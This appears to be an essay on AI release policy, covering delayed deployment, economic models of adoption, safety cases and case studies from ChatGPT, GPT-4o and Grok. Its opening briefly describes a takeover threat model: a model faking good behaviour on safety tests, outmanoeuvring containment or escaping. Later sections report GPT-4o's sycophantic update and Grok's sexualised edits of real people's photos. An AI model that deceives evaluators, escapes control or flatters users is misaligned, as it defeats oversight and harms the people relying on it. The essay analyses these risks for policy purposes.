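The argument starts inside AI companies, where staff use a new model for research, including building its successor, before anyone outside has it. If a model with bad goals takes over that research, it can shape the goals of every later model. By the time a model powerful enough to seize control is ready for public release, testing it and stopping the release would probably come too late. The model may pass safety tests by faking good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people trying to contain it, or escape, and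 rivalry between companies or countries will add pressure to release it.

Delaying release also has disadvantages. If the public sees only models that are months old, voters and officials won't understand what the newest ones can do. A few people in one company will have abilities that nobody else can match, and outside safety researchers will have to study weaker systems. The post recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company's staff had been using since 24 February and the public still could not use four months later.

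Companies already use such models internally. By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents did 3.1 days of work in its research organisation for every day of human work. Slowing internal development may also be hard. According to the same post, when OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the computing power it gave to one kind of training experiment on that class of model fell by 59 percent in the following week, but experiments on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

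The post lists several doubts about its own argument. Delaying release probably reduces the short-term risk of misuse, such as making biological weapons, though the medium-term effect is unclear. Public release also helps competitors, who can use the model for their own research or train on its outputs, so it may speed up the whole race, which the author considers possibly the biggest drawback. Delaying public release might also be a useful first step towards delaying development itself. The author calls the post less polished than usual and is far from confident that policies that delay release are harmful overall.

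These doubts are reasonable, and the argument is also narrower than the case for iterative deployment. It concerns AI takeover and the concentration of power, and its premise is that the most dangerous use happens inside the company. It gives little reason to rush an untested medical chatbot to the public. It is also compatible with specifying uses before release, if the developer does so while its own staff are using the model. Anthropic had four months to write down what Claude Mythos was for. A rule requiring a specification before *internal* use would even address the main concern behind the argument.

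### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but people don't yet know which changes it needs. By the time they know, firms have invested in it, other products depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood the traffic and pollution cars would cause, they had built their cities around them.

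Supporters and critics of early deployment can both cite the Collingridge dilemma. Supporters emphasise that nobody can know much at the beginning, so developers should release systems and find out, while critics emphasise that systems become harder to control over time, so developers should set limits while they still can. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and decisions that people can easily correct, and actively looking for mistakes, rather than releasing blindly or relying on perfect foresight.

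A developer can alter a general-purpose chatbot overnight, unlike a motorway, but people can come to depend on it within months. Schools rewrite their homework, firms dismiss the staff who used to do the work, and other companies build products on the same model. With an early launch, the developer learns about the system sooner but also reaches the stage where changes are hard to make sooner. Which effect is larger depends on how fast the developer learns and how fast people come to depend on the system.

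### Two economic models

Economists have modelled this trade-off, with results that differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If that happens, some sectors can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's power. The longer no disaster occurs, the more confident people become that none will.

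In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that adopt the technology can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is still to come falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first, starting with the least dangerous sectors, and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent.

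If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because it makes a disaster worse, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In the model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order if the sectors that are most harmful to society are also the most profitable.

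Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve on this by letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and barring high-risk ones until the technology has proved fairly safe. They compare this policy to the EU AI Act's treatment of high-risk uses. To apply it, a regulator has to know what a system is for.

Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the parameters behind the 40-year figure are very uncertain, and that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse. Most important, they assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology, so people would learn nothing from deploying a system that they would not learn by waiting.

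*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes this assumption in a two-period model. In the first period, a planner chooses how widely to deploy AI, from not at all to everywhere. Each period of full deployment brings a benefit *b*, and also a larger damage *d* if the technology is harmful, which it is with probability *μ*. If it is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so full deployment is certain to reveal whether it is harmful.

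Suppose the planner can reverse the decision. A full launch has an expected payoff of *b − μd* in the first period. In the second, the planner keeps the technology only if it turned out to be safe, which has probability *1 − μ*. If *δ* is the weight that the planner gives to the second period, the launch is worth making when

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b ≥ 0, or μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(The January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the last bracket, but its payoff formula gives a plus.) A planner who expects more harm than benefit in the first period may still want to launch, because launching produces valuable knowledge. Gans calls this learning by doing, and it favours deploying sooner.

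The results change if the planner can't reverse the launch. An optimistic planner, who expects the benefits to exceed the harm, should then launch more cautiously than if there were nothing to learn. A pessimistic planner, if not too pessimistic, may launch on a limited scale to learn more. If learning happens in a laboratory and only needs time, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, it is never a reason to launch sooner. It doesn't change the first launch if the planner can reverse it, and tends to delay it otherwise.

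Gans thinks laboratory learning works well for products such as drugs and building materials, but less well where AI changes people's behaviour, as in schools and social media. In another paper, Gans reports that rules applied after harm occurs, particularly legal liability, outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability gives developers a reason to look for harms early, though courts will still need a standard for deciding which outcomes are harmful.

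### A worked example

Suppose that fully launching a system brings a benefit of 10 in each of two equally weighted periods. There is a 0.3 probability that the system is bad, in which case it also causes harm of 40 per period. The expected net benefit of a full launch in one period is 10 − (0.3 × 40) = −2, so on current knowledge the company should not launch. If the company knew before the second period whether the system was good, it could launch only if it was, for an expected benefit of 0.7 × 10 = 7. That knowledge is therefore worth 7.

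| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full launch that reveals the truth and that the company can reverse | −2 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 5 |
| Pilot with 10 percent of users that reveals the truth with probability 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Full launch that nobody can reverse | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Pilot with 10 percent of users that teaches nothing | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

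The reversible launch is worth more than never launching, as advocates of iterative deployment would expect. The pilot is worth slightly more still, because it risks only a tenth of the harm and gives up only a fifth of the knowledge. Even if the company can't withdraw the pilot, it is worth about 4.6, whereas the irreversible full launch loses 4.

The pilot beats the full launch only if its chance of revealing the truth, assumed here to be 80 percent, is above about 74 percent. Under Gans's rule, a pilot with 10 percent of users would have only a 10 percent chance of revealing that a system is harmful. After an uneventful pilot, the company would put the probability that the system is bad at about 28 percent. Launching would still have a negative expected payoff, so the company would stop, having lost 0.2.

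For common harms, 0.8 is more realistic. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to 1 in 10,000 users, a pilot with 16,000 users has about an 80 percent chance of including at least one such case, however many users the product later has. Gans's rule fits better where the harm appears only when almost everyone uses the system. For example, a trial in one classroom can't show what happens when every pupil in the country has a chatbot and teachers have stopped setting essays.

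A pilot can find no problem without showing that the system is good. The total of 5.4 depends on the company launching only after a clear good result. Suppose instead that the pilot can only reveal harm, again with probability 0.8, and the company launches whenever the pilot finds none. It will then launch a bad system 6 percent of the time, and the total falls to 5, no better than a full launch.

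The reversible full launch also relies on the company's behaviour, since its total of 5 assumes that the company always recognises a bad system and always withdraws it. If it does so only with probability *q*, the total becomes

5 − 9(1 − q)

because there is a 0.3 chance that the system is bad, and keeping it for a second period then costs 30. A company that never withdraws anything gets −4, exactly as if the launch were irreversible. The launch is better than doing nothing only if *q* is above 4/9, or about 44 percent.

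The value of *q* depends largely on whether the company has decided beforehand what would count as failure. Suppose its pilot shows that 2 in 1,000 answers about drug doses are dangerous. If the company has committed in writing to withdraw the feature above 1 in 1,000, it must either do so or openly overrule the limit. If it has set no limit, the feature will already have customers while supporters and opponents of the launch disagree about whether the rate is too high, and the pilot won't have established whether the system is bad.

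A developer can discover new kinds of use and harm without setting a criterion in advance. OpenAI's staff didn't have to define spam before recognising it in GPT-3's logs, and no one could have listed beforehand every misuse they found. The developer does need a criterion to judge how much of a harm is too much, and to make sure that someone counts the cases. The criterion can be provisional, as long as the developer makes any changes before seeing the next result.

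In May 2019, during its staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI listed the factors it was considering, including how easily people could use each version, evidence of misuse, and how soon others might copy the model. It didn't say what level of any of them would make it stop. Later it reported that the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the half-size model's, which made the company more inclined to release it. It also reported that extremists could adapt the model and that detection was unreliable, and released it anyway. The decision was probably right, but outsiders can't tell which findings would have changed it.

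## The case against deploying without a stated use

A developer can decide beforehand what would make it withdraw a system without knowing what people will do with it. Many safety engineers consider that inadequate. They hold that nobody can judge a system acceptably safe until someone has said what it is for. Laid out in steps, their argument runs:

1. A system is safe or unsafe only in a particular use and setting.
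2. A developer that releases a general-purpose system leaves both open.
3. So nobody can support a claim that the released system is acceptably safe.
4. Nobody should field a system where lives or rights are at stake without being able to support such a claim.
5. So nobody should field a general-purpose system there until someone has stated its use and setting.

Khlaaf and Myers West apply this reasoning to military and other safety-critical systems. They argue that engineers have no standard method for assessing "general" safety because a method covering every context would be unworkable. In *ToB NTIA Comments*, Trail of Bits, the security company that published Khlaaf's 2023 paper, attributes the problem to the number of possible applications. This is a practical obstacle, and a developer could still test the most common uses.

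In an abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications but can't properly test an undefined one such as AGI. Jaiswal's 2025 summary of their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, quotes them calling the current products of the race to AGI "unscoped and thus unsafe". They want researchers to build well-scoped systems instead. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) similarly recommends that the field pursue specific engineering and social goals.

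Gebru and Torres also trace the pursuit of AGI to the eugenics movement, through a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether that label is informative. The point about testing holds either way, since an undefined system is equally hard to test whatever its builders believe.

### Does safety always depend on the use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, defend the first step with the example of phishing, in which a fraudster's email lures the reader to a malicious web page. The email itself may be an ordinary note about a project deadline. The harm comes from the linked page, which is not shown to the model, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails.

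Khlaaf and Myers West use the first step to argue for restraint, but Narayanan and Kapoor draw almost the opposite lesson from it. If safety is mostly not a property of the model, then withholding the model or making it refuse more requests won't achieve much. They would put defences where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners, and suspect that publishing a model's weights may matter less than people think. So the argument that developers should wait needs the fourth step as well as the first.

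Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them. They originally listed intimate images of adults who hadn't consented as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine who has consented. Many developers make their models refuse to produce any nude images, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is worthwhile because users lose much less than they would if models refused to write emails.

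Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that developers should sometimes intervene on the model and sometimes on the product or its setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. He is right, and the case for intervening on the model has grown stronger since. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that would-be bioterrorists could already find the information they needed online, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. That is reassuring only while models give little help with the hard parts. In cybersecurity, models now give more than a little help with them, and OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical before releasing it to the public.

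Even then, access depended on use, since OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The first step therefore holds for most claims that a system is safe, but a developer can sometimes show that a model is dangerous without knowing how people will use it.

### Can the deployer supply the missing use?

A police force can still state its own use for a model and test it for that. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that a narrow label doesn't make a model narrow. It also argues that if a general-purpose model performs any step in a chain of software, such as pulling names out of witness statements for another program to sort, people should treat the whole chain as general-purpose, because the model's faults pass into the result. A force that reaches the model through a supplier's interface also can't inspect its inner workings.

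That is a good reason to test the whole chain, but it doesn't make testing impossible. A hospital laboratory can check a supplier's test kits on samples with known results, even if it doesn't know how the kits are made.

A more serious problem is that many deployers never state a use. According to the paper, individual practitioners drive the uptake of general-purpose models in policing as much as formal programmes do. When an officer opens a chatbot on her own initiative, nobody is acting as the deployer. The paper proposes that before adopting a general-purpose model, a force record why no narrow tool would do. This would help even if the force always chose the general-purpose model, because it would have to name the task.

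The second step is therefore true of the developer's release, but a competent deployer can fill the gap for its own work. The rest of the argument applies where nobody has done so.

### "Safety revisionism"

A developer may publish a document arguing that its system is safe without having stated what the system is for. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while weakening its meaning. An earlier opinion piece from AlgoSoc (2023) described the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park as increasingly resembling "safety washing".

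The argument starts from a difference in how engineers and AI developers use the word "safety". Engineers mean preventing harm, even when the system does exactly what its makers intended. AI developers often mean that a model pursues the goals they intended or lacks dangerous abilities. A model could meet both of those conditions and still mistranslate an intercepted call.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how developers use the term "safety case". Google DeepMind's framework refers to a robustness target "set based on a safety case". They consider this backwards, because a safety case should show that a system meets a threshold that society has already accepted. A developer that derives the target from its own safety case sets the standard it is judged by. They also criticise "affirmative cases", in which a developer argues that its models won't cause a large-scale catastrophe without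 defining such a catastrophe or saying how unlikely it must be.

They think this matters because officials who approve military systems may take the term "safety case" to mean that a system meets military standards. The shift in meaning also makes safety easier to dismiss. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would be won by building things such as reliable power plants and not by "hand-wringing about safety", but power plants are reliable largely because of safety engineering.

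*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) offers a reply to this argument. It starts from a standard British military definition of a safety case and agrees that a case must state the conditions under which it holds. But it allows those conditions to include a wide release in which many people use the system however they like, provided that the developer states who has access and how.

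Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case concerns a model that anyone with a free account can use, while an AI assistant flags suspected abuse to staff. The case must show that the yearly chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below 1 in 10 million. It relies on an "inability argument", the argument that the model couldn't cause such an event even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues divide this into a series of dangerous abilities and call for evidence that the model lacks each one. They leave a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, after which the developer must write a new case.

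The logic is sound. If a model lacks an ability that an attack requires, a developer can make a claim about that attack that covers every use, so the third step of the argument is too strong. We can be confident, for example, that pocket calculators won't let people take over a power station, whatever people use them for. Buhl and colleagues also answer some of the complaints about revisionism. Their threshold is a number within the range that regulators in other industries accept for accidents of that size. They require the safety case to justify the developer's thresholds, and they treat a system as unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe.

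However, the reply covers less than it may seem to. A developer can't measure a risk of 1 in 10 million a year by waiting, since the 3/n rule would call for 30 million years without such an event. The developer has to estimate the risk by reasoning about the model's abilities, and Buhl and colleagues don't claim that their sample case would be sufficient even for a near-term system. Inability arguments also stop working as models improve, and OpenAI could hardly have used one for Astra's hacking skills. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to argue instead that their safeguards work or that the model won't misuse its abilities, but say that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of such systems reliably. Whether safeguards work depends on who is trying to get past them, so the setting matters again. The sample threshold, like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, also leaves out scattered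 deaths.

Some safety engineers take a position in between. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, agree that the frontier literature has departed from the practice it borrows from. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and crash-free testing is only part of the evidence. Most safety cases for frontier models are written after training and rest on testers having found nothing wrong. One published example offers no argument connecting its test evidence to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Feakins and colleagues also ask when a model that pursues a slightly wrong goal becomes a hazard. If it counts as one only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, developers can ignore lesser harms, such as the psychological effects of a chatbot that flatters its users. *Understanding as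 an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds that safety engineers commonly list the hazards first and then build the argument around them.

But Feakins and colleagues think developers can repair the method, and they sketch a case that runs from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. It addresses the risks that a model will help with weapons of mass destruction or only pretend to share its developers' aims. Its top claim, that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", is not tied to any particular use. So even engineers who know the tradition well accept that some safety claims can apply to every use.

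The charge of revisionism is fair when a company uses such a safety case to claim that its product is safe in general. It is much weaker against Buhl and colleagues, who say they address only catastrophes. A hospital considering a chatbot will learn from their kind of safety case about the risk of a mass-casualty attack, but not about whether the chatbot gives sound advice on heparin.

### Low stakes and human error

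The fourth step applies only to systems that put lives or rights at stake, which excludes most chatbot use. Some government work may fall outside it too. DefenseScoop, reporting on an interview with Khlaaf about US defence contracts, noted that experimental and research projects might not need such assessments. Khlaaf thought these contracts did need assessments, because the Pentagon had announced the contracts as a way to address critical national security problems.

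However, a general release does not distinguish between these uses. The paper on policing argues that low-stakes uses can also have a significant combined effect. If every officer drafts reports and summarises evidence with the same model, it may gradually change what the whole force knows and remembers, and nobody will be able to audit the change. The paper suggests that policing as a whole could reasonably be treated as high-stakes. That would avoid arguments about where to draw the line, but a canteen rota would get the same scrutiny as a safeguarding report. A force could get most of the benefit by applying the stricter rules to any text that goes into a record that someone else will rely on.

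Another objection to the fourth step is that people make mistakes too. If a system does a job more safely than the people who do it now, keeping it out of use leads to avoidable deaths, even if nobody can say whether it meets an engineer's threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a safety standard, at least in defence. They argue that comparing a system with the human average measures how well it does its task, while safety is about the harm it does in the process. They also argue that AI failures differ from human failures in distinct and unpredictable ways. Starr's work offers no precedent for comparing a system with human workers, because people could not do a reactor's job.

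The argument about averages is weak wherever people can count the harm directly. For example, injuries per million miles measure the harm done by both human drivers and driverless cars. The argument about different failures is stronger. Suppose human linguists miss 3 percent of threatening calls, more or less at random, while a model misses only 1 percent. But all the model's misses involve speakers of one dialect, who make 2 percent of the threatening calls, so it misses half of theirs. The model misses fewer calls overall, but anyone who discovers the gap can use that dialect to have a better chance of avoiding detection.

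This is a reason to break the comparison down by group and type of failure, not to refuse to compare, especially if nobody would otherwise translate the calls. But the comparison requires a stated task, since nobody can judge whether a chatbot is safer than a person without saying what the person is doing. A developer that defends a system on these grounds therefore has to state its intended use, as the critics asked.

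### Users as test subjects

People who use a newly released system help the developer find its faults, often without knowing it. Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks, and he regards introducing one as a social experiment. Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, was experimental in this sense, unlike a new bridge of a familiar design.

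Doctors who experiment on people must normally obtain informed consent, and an engineering ethics textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed the same for new technology. Van de Poel thinks this can't work. A developer may be unable to identify everyone the technology will affect. Even if it could, giving each person a veto would let one person block something of great value to everyone else. And the information a sensible person would want before agreeing may not exist yet.

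Van de Poel looked for the principles behind consent in three codes for research on people, including the Nuremberg Code, and derived 16 conditions for a responsible experiment with technology. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers can meet several of them. It can monitor the chatbot, change or stop it, and expand access gradually, and users can withdraw by closing their accounts. Other conditions are harder to meet. Democratically legitimate bodies should approve the experiment, and the people in it should be able to influence how it runs and when it stops. Vulnerable people should have extra protection or be left out, and people who suffer irreversible harm should receive compensation.

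The withdrawal condition protects users much better than anyone else. The Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters never agreed to the use of Copilot in a report about them, and had no account they could close to withdraw. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to employees, who may have to choose between using a tool and risking their jobs. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a paper on biofuels, argues that treating a technology as an experiment implies that someone can stop or adjust it. That is hard to reconcile with publishing a model's weights.

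Defenders of iterative deployment can also cite van de Poel. He prefers introducing a technology gradually to predicting its effects, partly because prediction tends to draw attention to thrilling but unlikely disasters, such as tiny robots that consume the planet. On benefits, he requires only that people can reasonably expect some for society. He doesn't require a list of uses or proof that the benefits will exceed the risks, because nobody can calculate the benefits or risks of a new technology. His conditions are duties that stronger moral reasons can override, and he warns against using them as a checklist.

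His framework therefore allows a disciplined version of early release. But its first condition is that the developer has exhausted other reasonable ways of learning about the risks. A company doesn't meet this condition if it lets the public find errors in its chatbot's advice about drugs when it could have tested that advice on volunteers. The public may also bear the risks without anyone learning much, especially if the developer hasn't said which outcomes it is looking for. *Editors’ Overview*, which introduces a collection of papers on the subject, reports Kroes's argument that "control" loses its usual scientific meaning when the experiment takes place in society.

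### Who decides how much harm is acceptable?

Khlaaf and Myers West object on democratic grounds that developers end up deciding how many deaths the public must accept. They base this on Starr, who held that in a democracy the technical expert's job ends with measuring the risk, and who saw experts making the decision as a sign of an autocratic society. Khlaaf and Myers West want new bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and courts to decide what level of harm is tolerable, for whom and in what contexts.

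Khlaaf and Myers West also think that talk of an arms race with China changes which harms count. Starr distinguished between societies that mainly protect the individual and societies that mainly protect the state. On the individual view, one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. He thought autocracies and militaries gave too much weight to the survival of the regime. Arguing that the country must adopt AI quickly or lose to a rival similarly puts the collective first. But calling this argument autocratic goes too far. On Khlaaf and Myers West's own account, democracies mix both views. Elected governments also ask individuals to bear risks for national defence.

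Developers can reply that they haven't taken a decision away from anyone. Legislators know that chatbots exist and can regulate them, and in most countries they have so far set no limit on the harm chatbots may cause. American reactors also ran for decades before the NRC adopted numerical safety goals. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that agreeing on such limits can take years or decades, and a rule that nobody may release anything until then would have the drawbacks of delay that advocates of early deployment describe.

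This is a fair defence of releasing a product before the public has agreed on how many deaths to tolerate, but it doesn't justify a company keeping its own limit private or not having one. If a developer published the yearly number of deaths it would tolerate from its chatbot's advice, legislators would have a specific figure they could reject.

The democratic objection is also separate from the argument about stated uses. A parliament could cap the total deaths from a chatbot's advice without listing any uses, and the public would then have decided how much harm to accept. An elected government could order its departments to adopt a chatbot without stating a purpose. That decision would have democratic authority, but nobody would have checked whether the chatbot was good enough for the work.

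## What early and restricted releases have shown

A developer that releases a system early expects to learn from its use and to correct mistakes before they do much harm. Several releases since 2022 provide evidence on both expectations. That evidence is uneven because much of it comes from the companies themselves, and releases that go badly attract far more attention than those that go well.

### ChatGPT as a research preview

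OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it wanted to get users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses, but did not say what users could rely on ChatGPT for.

OpenAI published a list of ChatGPT's faults. The model sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, followed harmful instructions, or changed its answer when a user slightly reworded the question. It usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking. OpenAI asked users to report harmful outputs, especially ones that could arise in ordinary use, and offered up to $500 in credits through a feedback contest.

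The inconsistent answers and the failure to ask questions both mattered later in the medical studies by Bean and colleagues and by Google. OpenAI knew of both weaknesses when it released ChatGPT. But it had not stated a use for ChatGPT, so nobody had to decide whether these weaknesses made it unfit for medical advice.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), published nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, gives the fullest account of what people do with it. By July 2025, about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Automated tools sorted a sample of conversations so that no researcher had to read them. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 percent to more than 70 percent. Nearly 80 percent of conversations were for practical guidance, seeking information or writing. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using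 ChatGPT*, classed 49 percent of messages as "asking" and concluded that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser.

Nobody could have said in 2022 what proportion of ChatGPT messages would go to each kind of use, so OpenAI did learn something from the release. The proportions are less useful for safety, because advice on homework and advice on illness both count as practical guidance. Chatterji and colleagues classified only 1.9 percent of messages as relationships and personal reflection, but someone asking whether to leave a marriage can lose much more from a bad answer than someone asking for a limerick. To find the uses that most need a risk threshold, a company has to sort conversations by what could go wrong in them.

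### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT started praising almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reported complaints that it was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's staff watched the early reactions for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

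OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what may have made a ChatGPT update too flattering. During the last stage of training, developers reward a model for better responses. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. User feedback, which the company had requested in 2022 to find ChatGPT's faults, was probably helping to cause one by 2025.

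Before OpenAI launched the update, some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy, or excessive flattery of users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users liked the update, so OpenAI launched it despite the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision.

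OpenAI had a written requirement that its models avoid sycophancy, but it never checked the sycophantic update against that requirement. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec has an entire section on the subject.

The A/B test was the kind of pilot a cautious developer is supposed to run, but it wrongly favored the update. Users tend to rate a model more highly when it flatters them, so a bigger pilot would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update. Testing directly for sycophancy would have taken little effort, and researchers had been publishing such tests since 2022. If the update had raised the share of flattering answers to a fixed set of prompts from 20 to 35 percent, running 300 prompts through each version would almost certainly have revealed the change.

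OpenAI corrected the fault quickly, which supports the argument that a company can learn and respond fast when it runs the model on its own computers and the fault is conspicuous. The tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to announce small updates, which it hadn't done in this case because it expected users to notice little difference.

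OpenAI also admitted a larger oversight. People had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which the company had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. This is good evidence that a list of uses written before release will not stay complete. However, the change was visible in OpenAI's own logs, and keeping a list of uses would have given the company a reason to look for it.

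### Users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and a partly overlapping 0.15 percent seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Among 700 million weekly users, these would be about half a million people in the first group and a million in each of the others. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method could change the estimates considerably.

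These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About 5 percent of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in any given year, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users. OpenAI could have predicted this from public health statistics. It could also have found such users in a small trial, since at the 2025 rate, a group of 2,000 users has a 95 percent chance of including at least one person who shows explicit signs of suicidal intent in a single week.

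OpenAI had improved its default model before it published these estimates. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses and giving advice. The company then used automated graders to test the model on difficult conversations, with more than 1,000 about mental health and a similar number about suicide.

| Type of conversation | GPT-5, August 2025 | After the October update |
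|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% of responses compliant | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |

The August model did best on suicide and self-harm, the only one of the three areas that OpenAI had long included in its standard safety tests. The three sets of conversations may differ in difficulty, but one would expect this pattern if developers improve what they measure.

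OpenAI wrote the definitions, chose the cases and built the graders, so the scores should be read with some caution. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable responses, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Still, the improvement was probably large, and it came quickly once OpenAI had defined the problem. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company launched GPT-5 in August while still working on better benchmarks for mental distress. OpenAI deployed the improved version on 3 October. It did not write the definitions until most of the three years since ChatGPT's release had passed.

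On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who had killed himself at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that his conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to his death. Seven more suits followed in November. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI set out a 120-day plan that included stronger protections for teenagers and a way for users to add trusted contacts, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI also began sending conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, which apply safety rules more consistently. Some of this work was under way before the lawsuit, so it is hard to know how much the suit sped it up.

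OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. It argued in part that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, which require minors to have a parent's permission. This defence relies on a usage policy, although OpenAI had never stated what ChatGPT was intended for. Whatever the courts decide, an engineer would call a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot foreseeable misuse and would plan for it.

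### Grok's image editor

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. On 29 December 2025, X offered users a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to Newswav. SpaceDaily reported that users typed requests such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes".

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 9 January. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including 23,000 that appeared to show children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

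The two totals differ partly because CCDH included men and children and counted any photorealistic image of a person in underwear or swimwear. According to an AFP report carried by LexisNexis, CCDH did not say how many of the images lacked the subject's consent. The estimate for children rests on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

Some early counts were less reliable. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh had found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* gives the figure as up to 6,700 an hour. The hourly figure is more consistent with CCDH's total, which works out to about 11,000 an hour.

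X had specified some limits. According to *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, a research group, X's terms of service prohibited sexualised content made without consent. Grok also usually refused to produce nudes, but it would edit photographs to show people in revealing clothes. Neither rule stopped the harm, because the terms applied to users without restricting what Grok could produce, and Grok's own limit covered nudity rather than consent.

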